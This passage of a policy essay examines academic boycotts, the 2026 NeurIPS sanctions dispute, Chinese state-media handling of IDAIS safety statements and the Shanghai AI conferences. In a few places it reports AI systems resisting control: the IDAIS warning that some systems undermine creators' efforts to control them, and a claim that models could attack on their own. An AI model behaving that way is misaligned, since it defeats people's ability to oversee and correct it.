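Scholars have argued most about the distinction between individuals and institutions in the dispute over boycotts of Israeli universities. In *Against Academic Boycotts* (Dissent, 2007), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that a boycott is a blunt instrument because it affects everyone at a university, including people who oppose their government's actions. She also asked why the campaigners had chosen Israel and not other countries with serious abuses. She preferred more targeted responses, such as censuring an institution for a particular act, publicly condemning the individuals responsible, refusing them honors, and helping the people they harmed. Under her approach, a Western university could denounce a Chinese police laboratory by name and refuse its director an honorary degree, while still inviting mathematicians from the same institution.

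The Palestinian Campaign for the Academic and Cultural Boycott of Israel, founded in 2004, defends institutional boycotts on the grounds that Israeli universities develop weapons and train soldiers, and so are part of the system it opposes. The anthropologist Maya Wind makes this case at length in *Towers of Ivory and Steel* (2024). Israeli universities reject the charge and point out that many of their staff are among the government's sharpest critics. Under the campaign's 2014 guidelines, working at an Israeli university is not in itself a reason to boycott a scholar. The exceptions are people who represent the state or a university, such as a rector or dean, and anyone recruited to improve Israel's image abroad. By the same rule, an organizer boycotting Beijing-AISI could invite its junior researchers but not Zeng.

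The campaign's original call exempted Israeli academics who opposed their state's policies. Critics objected that this amounted to a political test, and the campaign later dropped the exemption. A similar exemption for "independent" Chinese scientists would be worse, because they could qualify only by declaring themselves disloyal, which might end their careers.

The American Association of University Professors opposed academic boycotts in 2006, but since August 2024 it has accepted that they can be legitimate if they target institutions that violate academic freedom or the rights on which it depends. It still rejects political tests and boycotts of individual scholars for ordinary academic work. Tsinghua's dismissal of Xu is the kind of act the standard for institutions concerns, and it has nothing to do with surveillance contracts.

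In practice, people have not always kept individuals and institutions separate. In 2002 Mona Baker, who edited translation studies journals in Manchester, removed two Israeli scholars, Gideon Toury and Miriam Shlesinger, from the journals' boards. Shlesinger had chaired the Israeli section of Amnesty International. Baker said she was boycotting Israeli institutions and not Israelis, but both scholars lost their positions because of where they worked, even though nobody had asked them to represent a university.

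The distinction between scientists and their institutions works best for things a person can do alone, like writing a paper or giving a talk. It works poorly for joint grants, exchange programs and shared data, which need an institution to sign for them. A boycott of Tsinghua would leave an engineer free to speak in London, but it could end the exchange that brings her doctoral students there. Nussbaum's objection therefore still applies to a boycott of a whole university, even one that exempts individuals. The objection is much weaker against a refusal to work with one laboratory, since most of the people affected would be doing the work that prompted the refusal.

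### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

In the spring of 2026, the organizers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the three leading conferences for AI research, briefly adopted a rule that judged scientists entirely by their employers. The dispute began when the organizers released the handbook for authors and reviewers on 23 March, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

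The handbook said that the NeurIPS Foundation, which is based in California, had to follow American sanctions law and could not accept submissions from sanctioned institutions. It linked to a government search tool for identifying those institutions. Earlier restrictions had applied only to the Treasury's SDN List, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The tool covered far more, though accounts differ on how much. The Transmitter describes it as the Treasury's own sanctions search, which also returns Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy, including Huawei. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* describes a wider database that included the Commerce Department's Entity List, and says that the rule would also have affected researchers at Tencent. Neither the ban on buying shares nor the Entity List generally stops an American conference from reviewing a listed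 company's paper.

Chinese organizations responded within days:

- On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists, asked all Chinese researchers in the field to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit nothing to it. It threatened to drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences unless the organizers changed the rule.
- On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation made the same appeal and said it would delete NeurIPS from its own list without waiting, as HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026) reported.
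- On the same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national federation of scientific societies, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.
- On 27 March CAST stopped taking applications for money to attend. It also said that papers from the 2026 conference would no longer count as representative work in applications for its projects, though it would recognize a paper's influence if a Chinese scientific society had assessed it fairly (China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026)).

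Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced on 26 March that she would not referee papers for the conference.

NeurIPS apologized on 27 March, shortly after CAST cut its funding. NeurIPS (2026) said a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers had led the handbook to link to a tool covering more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. It said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations, and it replaced the link.

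The boycott came before the reversal but may not have been the main cause. If the foundation's account is true, it had a mistake to fix whether or not anyone complained, though the protests probably made it notice sooner. The Chinese societies did have leverage. Researchers in mainland China wrote 43.7 percent of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another of the three leading AI conferences, against 31.9 percent for the United States, according to a count reported by the financial news site cnyes.

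The apology did not fully satisfy CAST. A few days later it repeated that it would not fund anyone to attend in 2026, as UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* (2026) reported. But it now called submitting and publishing a scholar's legitimate right, and said it would attach no political or moral meaning to the choice. Scholars with other funding could go. They could also apply to have 2026 papers recognized, while earlier NeurIPS papers would count automatically. CAST was trying to separate scholars from an institution, with the usual problem that measures aimed at the institution, a foundation in California, fell first on individuals, in this case Chinese researchers who could not pay their own way to Sydney.

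### The rule that remains

The corrected rule still reaches individuals through their employers. In NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the foundation counts peer review, editing and publishing as services that it may not provide to anyone on the SDN List. It also refuses papers from any person or institution that it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". (The page places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, an odd slip in the text that was supposed to clear up the confusion.)

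Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN List at about 873. Many are traders and shipping firms that write no AI papers, so the rule affects Chinese researchers much less than the March handbook would have. Huawei's engineers, for example, can submit again. The rule matters more for researchers elsewhere. The United States put Russia's Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology on the list in August 2022, and on a plain reading the rule bars its doctoral students from submitting papers, even on pure mathematics.

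The word "affiliated" is also vague. Working for a listed university does not in itself put someone on the SDN List, so reviewing a paper that an employee wrote in her own time might be lawful. The foundation may fear that the review would still count as a service to her employer, and a small nonprofit has good reason to be cautious when the penalties are large. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested to The Transmitter that the handbook could at least state whether the organizers had asked the Treasury for an exemption. That would be easy for the foundation to do, and excluded scientists would know whether anyone had tried.

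NeurIPS also has an ethics code in its handbook, which applies to the research rather than the researcher's employer. It says surveillance should not be used to predict people's race or other protected characteristics, and it strongly discourages work that could deny people their rights (NeurIPS (2026)). Under that code, a paper on recognizing Uyghur faces would be objectionable even if its authors worked at an unlisted university. The sanctions rule would allow that paper but reject the Skolkovo student's mathematics. The ethics code therefore addresses concerns about surveillance better, although it relies on reviewers noticing the problem.

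It is not yet clear whether the quarrel reduced Chinese participation. The conference meets in Sydney from 6 December 2026, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris, and the organizers do not appear to have published submissions by country. The apology came more than five weeks before papers were due, so authors had time to change their minds. A researcher from Peking University and another from the Chinese company Ant Group remain on the organizing committee. A June copy of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* still listed NeurIPS in the China Computer Federation's top rank, but this is weak evidence because such pages are often out of date.

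The federation had lowered the rank of another AI conference, IJCAI, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to it than anyone else in 2026, and visa problems then kept many of them away, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). If NeurIPS follows the same pattern, visa problems will have affected attendance more than the boycott.

### Iranian papers and Huawei reviewers

American publishers had faced the same problem twice before, and both times the government turned out to want less than they had feared or than it had first demanded.

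In September 2003 the Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many journals, that it could publish a finished paper from Iran but needed a license to edit it, because even correcting the grammar counted as a service to an embargoed country. The Treasury reversed itself in April 2004, and according to The Transmitter, the IEEE could then continue reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Publishers and writers sued later that year to get a clearer rule, because Congress had exempted information from trade embargoes since 1988. In December 2004 the Treasury issued a general license for publishing. The license did not cover dealings with the governments of Iran, Cuba or Sudan, but it did not count universities, research institutions or their staff as part of a government, so American publishers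 could work with a professor at a state university in Tehran.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. The employees could still submit papers and attend conferences. IEEE worried that letting them review unpublished papers could give technology to a company on the list and break the export rules. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with IEEE's communications society. Within days Commerce clarified the rules, and IEEE let Huawei's employees review again.

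The two cases are only a partial guide to NeurIPS. The 2004 license dealt with embargoes on whole countries and the Huawei case with export rules, while the rule that NeurIPS kept concerns organizations the Treasury has named individually, which face stricter sanctions. But Huawei's engineers had been reviewing as unpaid individuals, as academics do, and IEEE excluded them because their employer was listed, until the regulator answered its question. An organizer in doubt should ask the regulator before announcing a rule, since waiting a week for clarification can prevent months of resentment.

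### One invitation in three forms

Organizers of a small workshop have more choice about whom to include than organizers of a conference with 20,000 submissions. Suppose an institute in London wants a talk from Lin Mei, a fictional engineer at Tsinghua who designs tests for dangerous behavior in AI models. She doesn't work on military projects, but another laboratory at the university does.

| Entry in the program | What it protects | What it costs |
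|---|---|---|
| "Lin Mei, Tsinghua University, speaking in a personal capacity" | The audience knows where she works, and the institute has made no agreement with Tsinghua | Some readers will miss the disclaimer, Tsinghua may still advertise the talk, and she has no official text to shelter behind |
| "Lin Mei, AI researcher" | Tsinghua gets no visible credit | The audience cannot judge her interests, critics will find her employer in a minute and suspect concealment, and Tsinghua may object that she hid it |
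| "Tsinghua University, represented by Lin Mei" | She can read an approved text safely, and the university can promise data or further work | Tsinghua gains the most standing, she can say little of her own, and the university may send an administrator in her place |

Showing the speaker's affiliation with a disclaimer is the best default for a talk. To make the disclaimer more believable, the institute should write to Lin rather than her dean, pay her travel costs directly, and keep Tsinghua's logo off the program. It should also list any other relevant post she holds, because omissions like those in the IDAIS lists make it look as if "personal capacity" is being used to hide institutional ties.

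Leaving out a speaker's affiliation rarely helps. A closed session where nobody may attribute remarks to a speaker would better protect Lin from punishment for what she says, though another guest could still report her. Leaving the affiliation out to spare the institute criticism misleads the audience for the institute's benefit.

Inviting Tsinghua as an institution makes sense when the institute needs something that only the university can give. Lin can explain her tests on her own authority, but she may not be able to share the test data or promise that her department will run the tests again next year. Before making such an agreement, the institute should vet the university as a partner.

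These labels don't change the law. If the Treasury put Tsinghua on the SDN List, the London institute would still need legal advice before paying Lin's fare. An author also could not avoid the NeurIPS rule by omitting her employer, because the conference requires authors to declare all current affiliations, even part-time consulting.

The institute should explain the options to Lin privately and let her choose, unless it needs a commitment from the university. She knows what her employer will tolerate, and she may prefer to come as a delegate even though her hosts would find a personal invitation easier to defend.

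## Signing joint statements that state media will report

Anyone can quote a signed statement for years, while a workshop talk reaches only the people in the room. Critics of engagement expect Chinese state media to quote such statements. They fear that an outlet in Beijing will report that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined Chinese scientists in a consensus, leave out what the signatories asked governments to do, and add a paragraph praising Chinese policy.

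The five outlets that matter most here are Xinhua, People's Daily (the Communist Party's newspaper), China Daily (the state's English-language paper for foreigners), Global Times (a combative tabloid owned by People's Daily) and CGTN (the state broadcaster's foreign arm). Limited searches found no report by any of them, in Chinese or English, on the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Shanghai and London. Search engines cover these outlets poorly, so short items may exist, but none of the three statements seems to have been a major story. Chinese officials and universities did publish accounts of some of the events around the statements, and of the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed.

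| Text | Chinese accounts | Credit to Chinese policy | Criticism of US export controls | The risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The government's account of its delegation's trip | Yes | By implication, in the vice minister's speech | In general terms |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | No state media report found | – | – | – |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | No state media report of the text found; official accounts of Hinton's meetings | Yes | None found | In general terms |
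| IDAIS London, April 2026 | No state media report found; accounts by Tsinghua | No | No | Yes, in detail |

### What Beijing did with the Bletchley Declaration

China's delegate at Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China two weeks earlier, so listeners could take his remark as a complaint about export controls, though he didn't mention any. In its account of the trip, the Chinese government said the delegation had promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi had announced that October.

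Wu spoke again in March 2024, at a forum in Beijing where Chinese officials meet foreign executives. He cited the Initiative and a new United Nations resolution on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, he does not appear to have mentioned the Bletchley Declaration, perhaps because Chinese diplomats prefer to work through the United Nations. This is only one speech, but Wu had represented China at the summit less than five months earlier, after British ministers overrode strong objections at home to get China there.

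### The red lines lose their name in Chinese

The Beijing statement of March 2024 makes demands that would be awkward for any government. Besides the red lines, the 24 signatories wanted countries to register AI models and training runs above a certain size. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and companies and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its rules met a global standard, as judged by an international audit (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). A Chinese newspaper that reported this last demand would have had to explain whether Beijing would accept foreign auditors, which may be one reason for the silence.

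The organizers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the text to them. It does not name the officials, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The statement's English title is "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence", but its Chinese title means "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", as Concordia AI points out in a footnote. A Chinese reader who saw only the title would learn that Beijing had produced an international consensus, but not that the statement called for prohibitions. The organizers can fairly reply that diplomats often name texts after places, as with the Bletchley Declaration. Still, a Western signatory who reads no Chinese may have put her name to a title she would have questioned.

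### A photograph in Shanghai

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025. On 24 July, Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the party's 24-person Politburo, received Hinton, Andrew Yao, and the American executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. The city published a photograph of Chen with Hinton the next day. The caption lists Hinton's Turing Award and Nobel Prize. In the article below it, Chen calls AI a strategic priority for Shanghai and encourages experts to pool their knowledge through the city's annual AI conference (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025)). Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, who said China attached great importance to both the development and safety of AI.

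The signatories were much blunter in the statement they released at the end of the dialogue. The IDAIS website quotes their warning that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Official accounts of the two meetings quote Hinton as saying that AI poses several safety risks and must remain under human control. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that neither account specifies which risks he discussed, though his public speeches that week were largely about losing control of AI.

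Officials in Shanghai had a use for the scientist but, as far as anyone can tell, little use for the statement he signed. This matters to anyone deciding whether to take part, because participants in a dialogue take most care over the wording of the statement. They don't agree on wording for a handshake with a Politburo member, so the host can describe it however it likes. Before accepting such a meeting, a visitor could ask who will publish an account of it and tell the host that she will publish her own.

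Five days after the dialogue ended, *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (Zhou, 2025), a China Daily article, opened with the news that Chinese and foreign experts had "reached a consensus" at the AI conference to advance coordination. A reader could easily mistake this for the scientists' statement, but the opening is vague enough to fit almost any conference.

### Tsinghua reports the London text

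The best Chinese coverage of an IDAIS statement came from Tsinghua, the university that employs two of IDAIS's founders. Its AI industry institute printed the London text in full on 27 May 2026, more than five weeks after the meeting. A week later another Tsinghua institute published an English summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It reports the warning about cyberattacks by people with little technical skill, adds that biological misuse is not far behind, and mentions the possible loss of control over autonomous systems. It does not credit Chinese policy or complain about American export controls.

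Tsinghua's summary of the London statement mentions stronger safeguards and better testing, but omits the demands that would bind governments and companies most: compulsory testing before release and a legal compact. The summary links to the full text, so the omission does little harm. The headline puts the university's own people first, as most university press offices would. If the statement raised anyone's standing in China, it was probably Tsinghua's, among people who already read its news pages.

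### Whose consensus Chinese diplomats cite

Neither of the two main Chinese diplomatic texts on AI governance cites a scientists' statement. The Global AI Governance Initiative came out before the first IDAIS meeting, but its drafters could have cited the extinction warning that senior Chinese figures had signed that May. The text on the foreign ministry's website welcomes contributions from companies, research institutions and individuals without naming any. It also opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a reference to American export controls. In November 2025, after four IDAIS meetings, China submitted the same Initiative to a United Nations panel in Geneva (Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025)).

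The Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence appeared on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue closed, so its drafters could hardly have used that dialogue's statement, though the earlier statements had been available to them for more than nine months. Some of the plan's 13 points resemble what the scientists had asked for, including more money for safety research, shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept, and a system for sharing information about threats, but officials could have found these ideas elsewhere. The conference issued the plan in its own name, and Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for carrying it out.

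Scientists and governments can use the same phrase to make different claims. In Venice in 2024, the scientists called AI safety a global public good (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). The Action Plan calls AI itself "an international public good" (Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The first claim implies that developers everywhere have a duty to provide more safety, while the second implies that a country that refuses to sell chips is withholding something that belongs to everyone. Chinese officials were calling their Belt and Road infrastructure program a public good years before Venice, so they may not have borrowed the phrase from the scientists. Signatories should still check what familiar words refer to when they appear in a Chinese government text.

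China's 2023 Initiative may also have influenced the scientists. It asks countries to stop terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal gangs from abusing AI, and in London in 2026 the scientists likewise concentrated on non-state actors. They had good technical reasons, since AI models had become much better at finding weaknesses in software. But Chinese participants could also discuss this subject freely because their government had already approved it.

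*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, credits the scientists with more influence. It says that unofficial dialogues produced statements, including the Beijing one, that "have informed" later official negotiations. This is plausible because some of the signatories advise their governments. But the claim would be stronger if it identified a clause that changed, and the two Chinese texts contain no obvious example.

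Chinese editors who want to praise their country's record on AI governance have better material in Xi's own words than in a statement by scientists such as Bengio. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In August, Global Times distributed an English article abroad through a commercial press release service. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) opens with questions from Xi's speech about how humans can live with thinking machines.

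American campaigners have made more use of such material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, compiled Chinese statements in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate. The memo quotes the Bletchley Declaration and the Initiative and lists warnings from Zeng Yi and Yao, but it omits the Initiative's passage about coercive measures. MIRI openly presents the memo as a collection of favorable signs and gives sources for its quotations. Still, critics who worry about what Americans come to believe about the Chinese government should look at American advocates as well as Xinhua.

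### September 2026

In September 2026, leading figures in the American AI industry began saying development was going too fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI said progress "should be slower", and a researcher who had left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If Beijing valued shared alarm about AI, it could have welcomed these statements.

The foreign ministry responded politely on 15 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had noted the remarks by some in the American industry, and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control. He then repeated Beijing's usual positions that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should have the main role. He also pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before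 (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026)).

Chinese media were harsher. The New York Times reported that some had called the warnings "fear marketing" by American companies that wanted to keep their lead. The Indian broadcaster NDTV repeated this under the headline *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which attributes the phrase to the whole country, although the article attributes it only to unnamed Chinese media reports. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column in The Korea Times, reports this warning and also includes the word "fearmongering", but that is the columnist Catherine Thorbecke's own word for what Silicon Valley is doing. A writer who says that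 Beijing dismissed the warnings should first check which Chinese speaker used which word.

State media were not always dismissive either. On 24 September, the day Xi landed in the United States, China Daily quoted two scholars from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy who wanted the two countries to discuss shared risks (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026)). One of them, Sun Chenghao, listed losing control of AI agents among those risks. Global Times also quoted Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of a Chinese AI safety company, as saying some models could already carry out attacks on their own. The article's headline, *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026), presents the subject as another area of competition.

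Another event in September tests more directly whether Beijing wants to be part of a consensus. On the 21st, more than 20 national and regional leaders, from countries including Singapore, Germany, Canada and Kenya, issued a joint statement calling for binding safety measures on the most advanced AI, including compulsory testing, independent assessment and possibly an international body to verify compliance. China did not sign, and neither did the United States, Britain, France, Japan or India (Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*). The statement remained open to further signatures. Signing would have made China look more responsible than the United States, but it would also have brought some obligations.

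All this is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing values any consensus on AI safety for the prestige it brings. Chinese officials seem to value consensus reached at meetings they convene or through the United Nations. China Daily (2025) said the Action Plan represented "a growing international consensus", although the plan came from a conference in Shanghai. A Western scientist who signs an independent text in Venice or London therefore gives Beijing less than critics suppose, and might give it more by endorsing a Chinese plan at a Chinese conference.

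Two things weaken this argument. The American executives wanted a general slowdown, whereas the IDAIS signatories ask for tests and limits on particular abilities. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to distrust a call for everyone to slow down when it comes from the country ahead, but it could still value the scientists' more limited requests. Chinese officials may also use a statement that the press doesn't cover, since a Chinese participant can describe it to them in a report that no foreigner will read.

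Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua center, wrote that experts in IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues were already discussing cyber and biological risks, so the main obstacles to official talks were political (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). She also recommended that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She does not claim that the IDAIS signatories agree with her about sanctions, and she criticizes Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda. But some signatories may not have expected the dialogues to be used this way, and one who supports chip controls would want to be able to point out that the statements take no position on them.

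### Whether coverage would persuade anyone

Even if state media had covered the statements heavily, the coverage would have raised Beijing's standing only if some audience believed it. The best evidence that foreigners can be persuaded is a survey experiment by Daniel Mattingly of Yale and his colleagues, with more than 6,000 people in 19 countries on six continents. Participants were randomly assigned to watch real videos from Chinese state media, videos from the American government, both, or unrelated material. The Chinese videos made viewers more likely to think that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. The share who preferred China's political model to the American one rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. The American videos were less persuasive, and people who watched both countries' videos still moved toward China on balance.

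That is a very large effect, and it gives the critics' fear some basis. Competence was one of the themes that worked, and a story about the world's leading scientists coming to China to make AI safe fits that theme. But the participants watched because the researchers asked them to, and few people abroad choose to watch CGTN. They also answered questions straight afterwards, and an opinion formed in a few minutes may fade within days. None of the videos was about a joint scientific statement, and a statement can't have this effect if state media don't report it.

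Audiences inside China may respond differently. In a survey experiment, the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that heavy-handed propaganda lowered Chinese respondents' opinion of their government but also made them less willing to protest. He argues that such propaganda displays the state's power without convincing anyone. A stiff report about foreign experts who admire Chinese governance might similarly fail to impress readers.

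The effect of a statement also depends on who makes it. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, who studies Chinese reactions to foreign pressure over human rights, found that American criticism can make people defend conditions in their country when it looks like hostility toward China. If people discount criticism from an apparent enemy, praise from the same source might impress them more than praise from a friend, because an enemy has no reason to flatter. That would fit the earlier arithmetic about selective signers, but it extrapolates from findings about criticism. A direct test would give Chinese readers a news item about an AI safety statement, listing foreign signatories in some copies and only Chinese ones in others, then ask all the readers how well their government manages AI. Dialogue organizers could fund such a study fairly cheaply.

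### Drafting choices for a signatory

Signatories have the most control over a joint statement before they sign it, and a statement on a narrow subject is harder for others to reinterpret. After a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025, NTI and a Chinese arms control association issued a joint statement limited to biosecurity and the use of AI in biotechnology. It would be difficult to present that text as support for China's views on who should govern AI. Broad phrases about global cooperation, shared benefits or a common future are much easier to reuse, because Chinese officials use nearly identical ones. However, a narrow text may leave out the danger the signatories care about most.

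Adding a line on misuse by governments would answer the complaint that these statements condemn only criminals and terrorists. Chinese signatories probably could not sign a sentence about surveillance in Xinjiang, but they may be able to sign one based on their government's own words, since the 2023 Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation in other countries. A draft could say, "States, like private actors, should not use AI to deceive the public or to violate human rights." Beijing and Washington would both claim to comply, but signatories could still cite the sentence when a journalist asks whether they have overlooked misuse by governments.

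If that fails, a weaker sentence should be acceptable to everyone: "We sign as individuals, and our signatures do not endorse the policies of any government or the other work of any institution." Western signatories can also publish a separate note about surveillance under their own names. This is more honest than a compromise too vague for readers to tell what it condemns. Chinese colleagues may want to see the note in advance, though, because they could face questions about it at home.

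Each language version needs a check by someone who did not write it. The simplest method is to have a second translator put the Chinese text back into English without seeing the original. That would have caught the missing red lines in the Beijing title and the two definitions of a non-state actor in the London text. The signatories should also agree on which version prevails if the two differ. They should agree on the title too, because more people will read it than the body.

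Publishing first is inexpensive and easy to arrange. If the signatories put both versions online at an agreed hour, with a short summary and the full list of names, reporters anywhere can compare later accounts with the original. The summary also makes it harder to leave out the main demands by accident. If officials will receive the text at a meeting, the signatories should publish it beforehand so that the host does not give the first public account.

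Corrections work better when someone is responsible for making them. In 2020 Chinese state media presented remarks by the German virologist Alexander Kekulé as evidence that the coronavirus had come from Italy. He had been describing how a variant spread from there, and he publicly called the reports propaganda. His correction reached readers of Western newspapers, but probably very few of the Chinese readers who had seen the original claim. In 2021, after Chinese outlets quoted a supposed Swiss biologist called Wilson Edwards, the Swiss embassy in Beijing announced that it could find no such person, and several outlets deleted their articles. An embassy carries more weight than a professor, but the case suggests that a quick, factual correction addressed to Chinese readers can have some effect.

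A group of signatories could name two people, one of them a Chinese speaker, to answer any serious misquotation within a day or so in both languages. The Chinese signatories should not have to contradict their own country's press. If an organizer refuses to agree to a correction procedure, a scientist has good reason not to sign.

She can also take part without signing anything. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centers held a workshop on warning signs and crisis coordination, under a rule that forbids participants to reveal who said what. Xiao wants more settings like this, where experts can disagree without "reputational consequences" for themselves or their institutions. That is reasonable for technical disagreements, but outsiders can hardly judge a meeting they know nothing about, so participants should at least disclose who attended,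 who paid and what the subject was.

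## Attending, hosting and inviting to AI conferences

A scientist who refuses to sign joint statements may still accept an invitation to speak at a conference. Conferences give the host more ways to gain legitimacy than signed statements do. The host chooses the theme, speaking order and seating. It can put a Nobel laureate on the program the day it announces a policy, so that a plan drafted by officials appears to come from a meeting of experts. Domestic media get pictures of foreigners listening to the country's leader.

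How much this helps depends on who sees the pictures. A Chinese viewer may take them as proof that the world respects China, and a minister from a poorer country may conclude that Shanghai is the place to ask for help with AI, while an American senator may instead think worse of the guests.

### The World AI Conference in Shanghai

Shanghai has held the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) every year since 2018. No official as senior as the premier attended before 2024, according to Concordia AI, which runs a safety forum there and so has a stake in the event.

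| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by | Premier Li Qiang | Xi Jinping, attending in person for the first time |
| Foreign researchers who spoke | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Patterson, Gillian Hadfield | Richard Sutton, John Hopcroft, Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson |
| Announced or launched | The Action Plan on AI governance; a proposal for a world AI cooperation organization; a governance center in Shanghai | The World AI Cooperation Organization; documents on development, AI agents and ethics |
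| Safety sessions | A plenary on development and safety; 16 forums on safety and governance | Concordia AI's forum; a Tsinghua forum on governance; a closed evening dialogue on critical infrastructure |

The clearest beneficiary in 2025 was the China AI Safety and Development Association. Then five months old, it ran the first WAIC plenary devoted to safety, in which Hinton, Bengio and Patterson all took part. At the same session Huo Fupeng, an official of China's planning agency, said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government", which no official had said in public before. That support must have come before the plenary, so the foreign guests did not win it. But people abroad who were deciding whether to treat the association as China's counterpart to the British or American safety institute now had its official backing and the participation of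 three Turing Award winners as evidence.

There was also some progress on safety at the conference the guests attended. The head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests models and helps write standards, warned the plenary that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Five more Chinese companies joined a set of voluntary safety commitments, bringing the total to 22. However, the new version of the commitments no longer mentioned AI agents or robots by name and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies were asked to prevent.

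The organizers' press release for the following year shows what speakers should worry about. GlobeNewswire's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) summarizes talks by Sutton, Hopcroft and Bengio, describes some panels and prizes, and then announces that three "global documents" were published "building on the consensus". DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists, reports that two Chinese government agencies were behind at least two of these documents, and that one has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Nothing in the release suggests that the three scientists had seen the documents, but a hurried reader would assume they had agreed to them. Bengio did get something in return, because the release also reports his call for mandatory safety verification, which would bind Chinese developers too.

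State media gave more attention to politicians than to scientists. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi, the United Nations secretary-general António Guterres and the president of Kazakhstan, but mentions no scientists. Xi also posed for a group photograph with the guests, as the South China Morning Post showed, and used his speech to object to the "overstretching" of national security (Fortune, 2026), a complaint about American export controls. A foreign computer scientist in the audience was present for this complaint but had no part in it.

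Specialists who attended or followed the conference disagree about how seriously to take what Xi said on safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that it was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, and that it was not yet clear whether he meant by it what Western safety researchers mean. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, quotes a leading safety researcher who joked in Shanghai that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". But Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, heard from people close to Chinese regulators that "safety" in practice still meant mostly security and control of information. If foreign scientists have influenced Chinese leaders through these conferences, they seem to have changed what the leaders say more than what the regulators do.

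### The World AI Cooperation Organization

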